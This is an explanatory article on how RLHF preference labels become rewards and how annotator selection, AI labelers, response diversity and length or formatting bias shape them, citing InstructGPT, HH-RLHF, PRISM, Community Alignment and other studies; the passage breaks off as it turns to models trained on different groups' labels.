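# Who labels RLHF preference data, and how annotator groups, AI annotators and length bias shape the reward

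## How preference labels become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of which response is better. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model that scores responses, then adjust the language model until it writes responses that score highly. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and the method has since become a standard stage in building chatbots.

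Developers use comparisons when they can't check answers automatically. A program can often check a piece of code or the answer to a mathematics problem. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers skipped RLHF because every prompt in their training data had an automatic test of correctness. No such test can determine which of two poems is better. But someone who could never write a good poem may still recognize one, because judging is much easier than writing, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF.

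Preference labels depend on who makes them as well as on the quality of the responses. Some developers use another language model as the labeler, and its preferences may differ from people's. Both people and models may favor responses that are long or heavily formatted. How much these differences and biases affect the finished chatbot depends on the steps between labeling and the chatbot's behavior.

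### The pipeline

For each prompt in a set, a language model writes two or more *candidate responses*, and an *annotator* marks the best one. The annotator is usually a person, but can also be a language model, called an *AI annotator*. A prompt with two responses, one of them marked as preferred, is a *preference pair*. Developers train a *reward model* on these pairs to give a numerical score to any response, including those no annotator has read. They then train a language model, called the *policy*, to produce high-scoring responses.

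*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned preference labels into a reward for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it chose with a screening test. They ranked four to nine responses at a time for the reward model's 33,000 training prompts. This saved effort because a ranking of four responses yields six preference pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass. The team therefore kept the pairs from each prompt together during training. The last stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The reward model scored the policy's responses in place of the annotators, whose judgments influenced the policy mainly through those scores.

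Some developers now collect no labels of their own. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, takes prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, and discards their labels. The policy writes its own responses, an existing open reward model scores them, and the recipe subtracts a penalty that grows with response length. The annotators whose labels were used to train that reward model therefore still influence the new policy, though the recipe's developers did not recruit them.

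### From choices to scores

A single label holds very little information because it records which response the annotator preferred but not why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on responses from many language models. The question was who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second response.

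To get from such choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank things from pairwise contests. It makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards. For responses A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

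The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. Conversely, the reward difference is the natural logarithm of the odds. If annotators choose A over B 55% of the time, the odds are 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, so A's reward is about 0.20 higher. A response that wins 75% of the time leads by 1.10, and one that wins 90% of the time leads by 2.20.

Nobody computes these leads pair by pair, because most pairs in a dataset have only one label. Developers instead adjust the reward model to minimize a loss, averaged over all preference pairs:

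loss = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response))

The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other and large when it scores below. If 100 annotators label the same pair and 55 choose A, then widening A's lead lowers the loss on those 55 labels and raises it on the other 45. If the reward model is flexible enough to fit that pair, it settles at a lead of 0.20, where the two effects balance.

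The loss depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that responses written by their annotators averaged zero.

### From scores to behavior

The obvious next step would be to train the policy for the highest possible reward. That tends to go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it learned from, and a policy under pressure to score highly can drift away from them. Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The policy is trained to maximize

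average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x. The best policy is then

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. In words, the best policy takes the starting model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that rises exponentially with reward. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, and A has the reward lead of 0.20 from before. With β at 1, the policy writes them in a ratio of 55 to 45, exactly the annotators' split. A smaller β makes the ratio more lopsided, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that policy training can magnify errors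 that look minor in the reward. Real training only approximates this solution, usually through many small updates on responses that the policy has just written.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same labels without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula above for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The term with Z(x) is impractical to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only their difference, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and the starting model:

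DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)))

Here y₁ is the preferred response and y₂ the other. Training raises the probability of y₁ relative to y₂, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. DPO is simpler to run than training with a separate reward model, but it relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption, and quirks in the labels directly affect the policy. It also learns from a fixed set of responses. *Rufus-Air* chose a reward model over DPO so that the reward would apply to what its policy was currently writing.

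### Where annotators, AI and style come in

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as the product of three distributions:

P(prompt) × P(two responses, given the prompt) × P(label, given the prompt and responses)

Someone supplies a prompt, a language model generates responses, and an annotator labels them. The choice of annotators, whether human or AI, mainly affects the labels. Different groups of people and AI annotators can all label the same prompts and responses, so researchers can compare their labels directly.

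A *style effect* is an influence of form rather than content on a label or score. It requires candidate responses that differ in style and an annotator who responds to the difference. If both responses in every pair use bulleted lists, the labels can't show whether an annotator likes them. Movva and colleagues use the term *measurable preferences* for the ways in which a dataset's paired responses differ, and *expressed preferences* for the differences that predict the labels. In data from LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, they found that formatting was both. Paired responses often differed in their use of headings, lists and bold text, and the response with more of this formatting had a win rate 19 percentage points higher, with length held constant.

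The way developers generate responses can matter as much as the instructions they give to annotators. Annotators for the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets were both asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, with settings that encourage variety, and Movva and colleagues found that its pairs differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model, prompted to give four responses with diverse values. Its pairs differed more in substance and had a fairly uniform style, so developers can learn less from them about annotators' style preferences.

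The division is less clean when annotators write their own prompts, because changing the annotators then changes the distribution of prompts too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also like technical answers. Their labels alone don't show whether other users would want the same answers, or what the experts would want on everyday topics. They tested a similar problem on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Their reward models received the standard for each label as an input. But when each standard had appeared only with its own prompts in training, swapping the prompts reduced accuracy to just below 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

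### Reasons and the features that accompany them

In the South African example, the preferred response was correct, but it was also longer (33 words versus two) and included a caveat. A reward model that scored accuracy would fit this label as well as one that scored length. Only pairs in which the short response is right and the long one is wrong could distinguish the two models.

More data does not automatically solve this. Liu and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, fitting it to preference pairs is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. The regression cannot separate the weights of two features that always rise and fall together, and it needs a great deal of data to do so if they usually do. Many features of good writing are correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention completeness and conciseness.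 A complete answer tends to need elaboration, so annotators rarely see one that is both complete and short.

They also measured the resulting loss of accuracy, using UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each response separately for truthfulness and instruction-following. They created labels from a known rule that weighted instruction-following three times as heavily as truthfulness, then trained reward models on only the text and labels. When the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6 in the training pairs, the reward model correctly predicted 67.8% of new labels if that correlation still held and 59.7% if it was negative. The training correlation can't explain the whole drop, because accuracy also fell, from 69.3% to 64.5%, when the qualities were uncorrelated in training. But the gap widened steadily as the training correlation rose, and 0.6 is realistic, since the correlation across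 all of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

The same mistake could easily happen with length, tone and formatting. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if most preferred responses in a dataset are detailed and polite, Bradley–Terry training may raise the weight on detail and politeness for all prompts, even where they are irrelevant. This can happen even if the annotators did not choose responses for those qualities.

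A learned reward can predict held-out preference labels accurately and still lead to the wrong behavior. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards for simulated robots on more than 52,000 preference pairs. For a robot that feeds a patient, the learned reward predicted 97.6% of the test preferences, but a robot trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon had approached from in front of the face. The learned reward therefore increased as the spoon moved further in that direction, and a spoon behind the patient's head scored higher than one at the mouth. Simulated robots are very different from chatbots, but this kind of error would be just as hard to spot in text, because the test pairs usually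 come from the same source as the training pairs and share their correlations.

A good fit to the Bradley–Terry model also does not show that the labels reflect careful judgment. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who fall back on habit when not paying full attention, for instance by choosing a familiar format. Labels from a consistent habit fit the model perfectly, but they can reverse the ranking the same annotators would have given after some thought.

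### One reward for all annotators

The reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt x and the response y, but not on the annotator. Halpern and colleagues point out that this implies annotators are interchangeable and that, when they disagree, they are making noisy observations of one shared preference. For some tasks that is a fair approximation. But InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, and the reward model has to treat all their disagreement as chance.

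*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of the students come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who need it. This happens without any annotator error, because the single reward merges two groups with different needs, in effect by a voting rule that gives the larger group more weight.

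The label percentages alone do not show that this has happened. In the pair that splits 55 to 45, every annotator might be nearly indifferent and choose A 55% of the time, or 55% of annotators might always choose A and 45% always choose B. The Bradley–Terry model assigns A a lead of 0.20 in both cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that repeat labels from the same annotator can distinguish them. Two different annotators disagree 49.5% of the time in either case. If one annotator labels the pair twice, independently, the two labels also differ 49.5% of the time when everyone is nearly indifferent, but never when the population is split.

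Repeat labels measure how much lasting disagreement a pair provokes, but identifying the types of annotator and what each type prefers requires more information. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), comparisons of two responses cannot identify those types, so annotators have to rank at least three. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four or more, but the training loss split each ranking into pairs.

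## Choosing annotators and the responses they compare

Whether disagreement among annotators is a problem depends on what job the developer wants them to do. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a popular song that contains a slur, and an annotator must choose between a response that prints the word and one that masks it. The developer might want the annotator to apply company policy, to report what most people would find offensive, or to decide on the public's behalf. These jobs call for different people, and even the same person might choose differently in each.

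### What annotators are for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls these three roles extension, evidence and authority.

Under *extension*, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every response. A good label is the one the designers would have given, so the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. The developer should recruit people who tend to agree with the designers and dismiss those who often disagree. The instructions should tell annotators to apply the designers' standard, for instance by choosing the response that best fits company policy.

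Under *evidence*, annotators supply knowledge that the designers lack. If the question is whether a response gives the right dose of a medicine, the developer needs annotators with medical expertise and should ask them to judge from what they know. In the song example, the knowledge is about public opinion, so credentials matter much less and the simplest approach is to recruit a representative sample of the public.

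Under *authority*, labels count because of who the annotators are, whether or not they have special knowledge. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. They have to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer has to accept their decisions as at least somewhat binding. The instructions should make the stakes clear, for example by asking whether the system should be able to produce a response at all.

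Coyne argues that annotators can have authority over a developer even though they work for it and answer questions it wrote. Organizations often create bodies with power over them, as governments do with independent agencies, and a developer could write the questions without interfering with the answers. That seems right in principle, but it requires a commitment from the developer. Companies that later download a public dataset aren't bound by it, so even a perfectly representative one gives them only evidence of what people prefer.

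The annotators' role also determines whether a diverse pool is worth paying for. For extension, diversity isn't worth paying for, and a pool that resembles the designers may do better. For evidence about public opinion, the pool should match the population's proportions. For evidence about harm, including a wide range of people matters more than matching those proportions, because often only the people a response would hurt can see how it would hurt them. For authority, the pool's legitimacy comes from being representative.

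Some of these roles conflict. A developer that screens annotators for agreement with its designers cannot then present their labels as the public's views, because it has excluded the people whose independence would have mattered. The roles of evidence and authority are easier to combine. For instance, people have reason to obey a jury both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court picks jurors at random.

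Coyne therefore recommends choosing a role for each kind of judgment. A chatbot's tone is largely the company's own business, which favors extension. Factual accuracy calls for evidence from qualified people, and offensiveness calls for evidence from the community. Authority suits the question of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, because the facts are clear but the decision to decline is political. This approach is more expensive, since each kind of judgment needs its own annotators and instructions, and someone still has to decide how much each should count in the final reward. Coyne leaves that question open, but points out that a single reward already contains a hidden weighting.

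### Five pools compared

Published annotator pools differ in size by a factor of more than 100. The table's figures for PRISM and its annotator count for Anthropic's dataset come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset.

| Dataset | Annotators | Location or nationality | Basis for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
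| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 | Mostly Filipino, Bangladeshi and American, among the 19 who answered a survey | Agreement with the researchers; skill with sensitive content |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 115, with most labels from 28 | United States | Volume and quality of conversations |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | Includes balanced US and UK samples, 473 people in all | Demographic balance |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | More than 6,400 | 77 countries and regions | Degree, work experience or language fluency for specialist tasks |
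| Community Alignment (2026) | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Demographic targets; attention and quality checks |

InstructGPT is the clearest case of using annotators to extend the researchers' own judgment. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and by proxy to OpenAI's. Candidate annotators flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded these, looking for an average of six out of seven. During the project, the researchers answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

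OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so during screening it also asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. Coyne considers this mildly self-defeating, because OpenAI used the question to find insight its researchers lacked but used the agreement tests to reject candidates who saw things differently from those researchers.

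The screening may not have changed the results much. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These annotators preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group did, and they agreed with one another slightly more often (77.3% versus 72.6%). But because both groups came from the same vendors, the comparison is weak evidence about people those vendors don't reach.

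Instructions and examples also do not guarantee that annotators will judge as the designers would. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, the researchers supplied written instructions and about 100 comparisons of their own. On summaries, two annotators made the same choice 46% of the time, but an annotator and a researcher did so only 38% of the time. On a task about the sentiment of a text, two annotators agreed 38% of the time, while an annotator and a researcher agreed 44% of the time.

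Anthropic took a looser approach with HH-RLHF, and Coyne classifies it as evidence. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of what developers have published about their training data, Anthropic recruited US workers with a "master" qualification on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, kept the most prolific, and later added others from the freelancing site Upwork. It did not screen them for agreement and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke harmful responses and then marked the more harmful of two. The researchers hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. But most labels came from only 28 people, and the annotators were not fully independent because the researchers discussed hard cases with them on Slack.

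NVIDIA's datasets show how recruitment has changed since then. *HelpSteer* (2023) used about 200 US-based annotators, hired through the vendor Scale AI. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400, from Scale AI and a second vendor, Translated. Its rules for choosing and instructing annotators suit collecting evidence about facts. Science questions went to people with a relevant degree, coding questions to people who had worked as software engineers, and questions in other languages to fluent speakers. Annotators could search the web to check claims but could not use language models.

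The annotators came from 77 countries, but the data may contain a narrower range of viewpoints than that suggests. Three to five annotators labeled each pair, and Wang and colleagues kept only the three labels that agreed most, then dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. This makes sense for a coding question with a right answer, but on a matter of taste it can remove the differences that wide recruitment brought in. The choice of vendor may also affect the labels. Scale AI's annotators tended to call one response clearly better, whereas Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained annotators differently, but the two groups also had different prompts, and Translated's may have been easier.

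Community Alignment gave its annotators nearly the opposite of InstructGPT's instructions. They were to rely only on their own opinion and to disregard what the company or anyone else might value. The vendor paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Zhang and colleagues wanted annotators in each country to match its users of generative AI in age, gender, ethnicity and education, and they are unusually frank about how far they fell short:

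- People over 55 struggled with the labeling software and needed help by video call.
- In India, 69% of the annotators were men.
- France, Italy and India have little or no official data on ethnicity, so the team used substitutes such as immigration status.
- Everyone needed some English, because the instructions were in English and annotators had to explain their choices in it. More than three-quarters of the US annotators, and more than 80% of the Indian ones, had completed post-secondary education.

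A second round of recruitment targeted the missing groups. The team then selected 2,215 people who roughly match their countries in age, gender and ethnicity, but could not match education. The data mostly reflects educated people who are comfortable with computers, which limits its value to developers as evidence of what the public wants.

The number of labels per person and per prompt also matters. The median annotator made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Each PRISM prompt had only one annotator, so researchers can't compare how different people judged the same responses. At least ten people labeled each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment.

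### What laboratories disclose, and what a dataset should record

The fullest accounts of annotators at the large laboratories are still those from 2022. Chalkidis reviewed documents for six families of models, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. OpenAI described InstructGPT's annotators in detail but published nothing about selecting annotators for GPT-4 or its successors. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention several "data work platforms" and list the kinds of tasks workers do. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for certain projects, but did not specify whether those projects include preference labeling.

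Lambert writes in his 2026 book on RLHF that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is also unknown. One likely reason is that laboratories usually buy labels from vendors, whose standard terms often forbid buyers from publishing what they make with the labels. Even a smaller contract costs around $500,000, and a company that has paid for the data may not want to share it with competitors.

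Some of the information is easy to collect. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI gave its annotators an optional, anonymous survey and assured them that it would not affect hiring or firing. Twenty-one responded. The paper's reason for publishing the results was that, as tasks become more contentious, the annotators should include members of the groups that a model will affect. Judging by the cases above, a preference dataset should record at least the following:

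- **The annotators' role and complete instructions, including changes.** InstructGPT's annotators put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.
- **Recruitment and removal.** This includes the vendors, the tests, the cutoffs and the number of people removed. Community Alignment removed more than 350.
- **Labels per annotator.** A total of 115 annotators means something different when 28 of them did most of the work.
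- **Demographics, with the number who answered and separate entries for residence, nationality and ethnicity.** In InstructGPT's survey, 53% gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. Chalkidis reports this as the share of annotators based in Southeast Asia.
- **Languages, pay and permitted tools.**
- **An anonymous identifier on every label.** HH-RLHF has none, so nobody can check whether its annotators fell into groups with different preferences.
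- **The source of the candidate responses.** This should include the models, their settings and any special prompts.

The last item is not about annotators at all, but it limits what their labels can reveal.

### Why similar responses waste a diverse pool

As with style, labels can reveal a preference between values only if the responses differ in the values they express. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate responses are secular, recruiting more religious annotators would not help, because they would still have to pick a secular response and their labels would reflect something else, such as warmth or length.

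To find out how common this problem is, the team compared what people want with what models write. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people who were not among the dataset's paid annotators, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and picked the best of four responses. One was the default response of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The team chose the other three by hand to represent two opposing values and a balance between them.

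The analysis used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational ones (reason, individual choice, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (autonomy, diversity, participation in decisions). In a smaller pilot study, people's preferences had differed more on these dimensions than on the others the team considered. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, the balanced response 0.5, and the traditional or survival response 0. Each participant's scores were averages over their choices.

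People differed widely within every country, but the spread was similar across countries. Recruiting in more countries may therefore add less variety than expected for everyday prompts like these. The models varied far less than people did. The team had 21 models answer the same prompts and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each response was more or less traditional (or survival-oriented) than the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. Only 41% of the human preference scores were at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some shifted toward traditional and survival values.

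The 41% is best read as a measure of the values people lean toward when they have a real choice, not as a sign that 59% disliked what the models wrote. Zhang and colleagues left out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama response, which was by far the most popular choice in some countries; US participants picked it 61% of the time, and Indian participants 35%. Excluding it made sense because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values too, so keeping it would have given those values two of the four options. When they put it back, the scores shifted toward self-expression but remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

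The results for sets of four candidate responses matter more for preference data. These sets usually come from running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in the choice of each word. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets contained at least one traditional response, and 30% contained at least one survival-oriented response. More randomness did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values. Given the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four of its responses with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

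A rough calculation shows why showing annotators more responses is not a practical solution. Suppose each response has the same chance p of being traditional, independently of the others. The chance that a set of four contains at least one is then

1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15, which gives p ≈ 0.04

An annotator would have to read about 23 responses per prompt to raise the chance from 15% to 60%. The real number is higher because some prompts produce traditional responses more often than others.

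Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four responses by changing the prompt, as they did for Community Alignment. They asked a model to write all four at once and told it that the responses should "represent diverse values". They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because the model writes each response with the earlier ones in its context, which makes another response of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction did not mention either value, so the models could evidently write such responses but rarely did so by default. On the procrastination prompt, one of GPT-4o's new responses offered to talk through the task, another suggested starting with just five minutes of work, and a third defended slowing down.

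### Whether training can pick up the difference

A wider set of responses is useful only if a model trained on the resulting labels learns something it otherwise would not. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the opening prompts from PRISM and three sets of candidate responses: four independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and four diverse responses that Llama wrote together. GPT-4o, rather than people, labeled the responses. It always chose the one that best expressed a given value, as annotators who all wanted the same thing would, so disagreement among annotators would be unlikely to explain any failure to learn.

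The team then trained two Llama models and had GPT-4o compare their responses with those of the original models. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference. These are the results of DPO, after an initial round of training on the chosen responses, with traditional values as the target:

| Candidate responses | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One model, four independent samples | 49% | 50% |
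| 21 models (original PRISM) | 56% | 53% |
| One model, four diverse responses written together | 81% | 82% |

Using 21 models helped a little, and using one model with a better prompt helped far more. This is because DPO learns only from differences between responses. If two responses express traditional values equally, GPT-4o's choice between them is random, and over many pairs the random choices cancel out. Training directly on the chosen responses fails because imitating a response changes a model little if it would have written much the same one anyway.

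The pattern held for most other methods and values, but not all. Across the three methods that retrained the model, win rates for traditional values were 49–62% with independently sampled responses and 70–83% with diverse ones. Gains were smaller for secular-rational values, which the models already favored. The fourth method put ten examples in the prompt instead of retraining the model, and for survival values in the smaller model it did worse with diverse responses (43%) than with PRISM's originals (49%). Independent samples were sometimes useful too, and DPO reached 68% for self-expression with them. The comparison is harder to interpret for the reinforcement learning method, because the team often had to use a stronger KL penalty with independent samples to stop the models from collapsing into refusals, which also limits how much a model can learn.

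GPT-4o both labeled the data and graded the results. This is a fairly minor problem, because the experiment tests whether training can pick up a judge's preference, even if the judge is sometimes wrong about what counts as traditional. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labeled by hand, GPT-4o matched their labels 86% of the time for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% for survival versus self-expression. The experiment can't show whether people would notice the same change in the trained models. A bigger limitation is that it covers only two dimensions. Two are enough to show that ordinary sampling misses important preferences, but, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, they are weaker evidence that the new prompt would help with other kinds of preferences.

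Lambert advises developers to collect labels on responses from the model they are training, or a closely related one. Deliberately diverse responses are generated with an instruction that ordinary users would not give, so a reward model trained only on them might be less reliable on the policy's normal responses. Community Alignment partly avoids this problem by including one default response among the four in the first turn of each conversation. The win rates measured only values, so it remains unclear whether diverse candidates make the reward model worse at judging other qualities, such as accuracy.

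## Testing whether annotator groups produce different rewards

Even if women and men rate the same responses differently, chatbots trained on each group's labels may not behave differently. The difference may disappear when the developer turns ratings into comparisons, or it may be too small for training to pick up. An existing reward model can also fit one group's preferences better than another's even if neither group took part in its training. Three questions therefore need separate evidence: whether groups label differently, whether models trained on their labels differ, and whether an existing reward model fits some groups better.

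### Differences in the labels

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied both the labels and the models trained on them. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This gave 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a pool of 1,761, so about three people rated each one, and their ratings of the same response differed about 85% of the time.

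All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. To get a wide range of responses, the team used an uncensored open model, Wizard-Vicuna-7B, and sometimes told it to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. Because everyone rated responses from the same pool, the groups' ratings can't differ merely because the groups asked about different things.

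The team analyzed the ratings with a cumulative link mixed model, which estimates how much each characteristic of an annotator shifts the odds of a higher rating when the other characteristics stay the same:

rating ~ country + gender + age + politics + ethnicity + (participant) + (context)

The participant term gives each person their own baseline, so five ratings from one harsh person don't count as five independent signs that their group is harsh. The context term does the same for each response's context, apparently the instruction the model had received. Seven differences were statistically significant. The last column of the table converts each difference into the probability that the group would rate a response as having the quality, if the comparison group had a 50% chance of doing so.

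| Annotators | Quality | Odds ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black, compared with White | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black, compared with White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
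| Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

The paper's abstract reports that men rated responses "18% less toxic", but the supplement shows that this means 18% lower odds of calling a response toxic (an odds ratio of 0.821). The gap is about five percentage points for a response that women have a 50% chance of calling toxic, and less than two points for one that they have a 10% chance of calling toxic. The abstract also gives 27.9% as the conservatives' figure for emotional awareness, but that is the figure for sensitivity.

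The supplement lists 70 such estimates, 14 for each quality, so three or four would probably look significant by chance. At least three of the seven significant estimates would remain significant after a strict correction for this: those for men on stereotypical bias, Black annotators on sensitivity, and people in their fifties on helpfulness. Country made no significant difference to any of the five qualities.

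Even a real difference in ratings between annotator groups may not affect training. Suppose Black annotators scored every response higher for emotional awareness than White annotators did, by the same small amount. Both groups would still rank the responses in the same order, and a reward model trained on comparisons would learn the same reward from either group. The reward changes only if a group's ratings shift more for some responses than for others.

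Asking people to compare responses directly avoids this problem. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, did so with 23,404 people in the US and UK. (All three authors work for Prolific.) Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous chatbots for at least three turns, and then picked the better one or declared a tie. The team fitted an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and lets each of the 28 chatbots appeal more to some groups than to others:

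advantage of A over B = (skill of A − skill of B) + (group adjustment for A − group adjustment for B)

The group adjustment combines separate terms for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Age mattered most. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

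Chance alone would shift some ranks, especially in the lower part of the table, where many chatbots were nearly tied. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have affected age, ethnicity and politics about equally, and it probably doesn't explain why the shift for age was about twice as large. A bigger problem is that older people may have asked about different topics. A chatbot that is good at those topics would then rise in their ranking even if young and old had identical preferences. The statistical model also has no term for individual participants, some of whom took part several times, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

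Which characteristic matters most also depends on who is in the sample and what the researchers recorded. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed PRISM, whose annotators came from 75 countries, and found that what people wanted from a chatbot differed most by religion, location and ethnic group. Petrova and colleagues covered only two countries and did not divide people by religion.

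### Differences in the trained models

Ali and colleagues next used DPO to train separate models on the labels of different groups. They compared women's toxicity labels with men's, liberals' labels for emotional awareness with conservatives', and White annotators' labels with Black annotators'. The two groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. The team repeated each comparison with seven open models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

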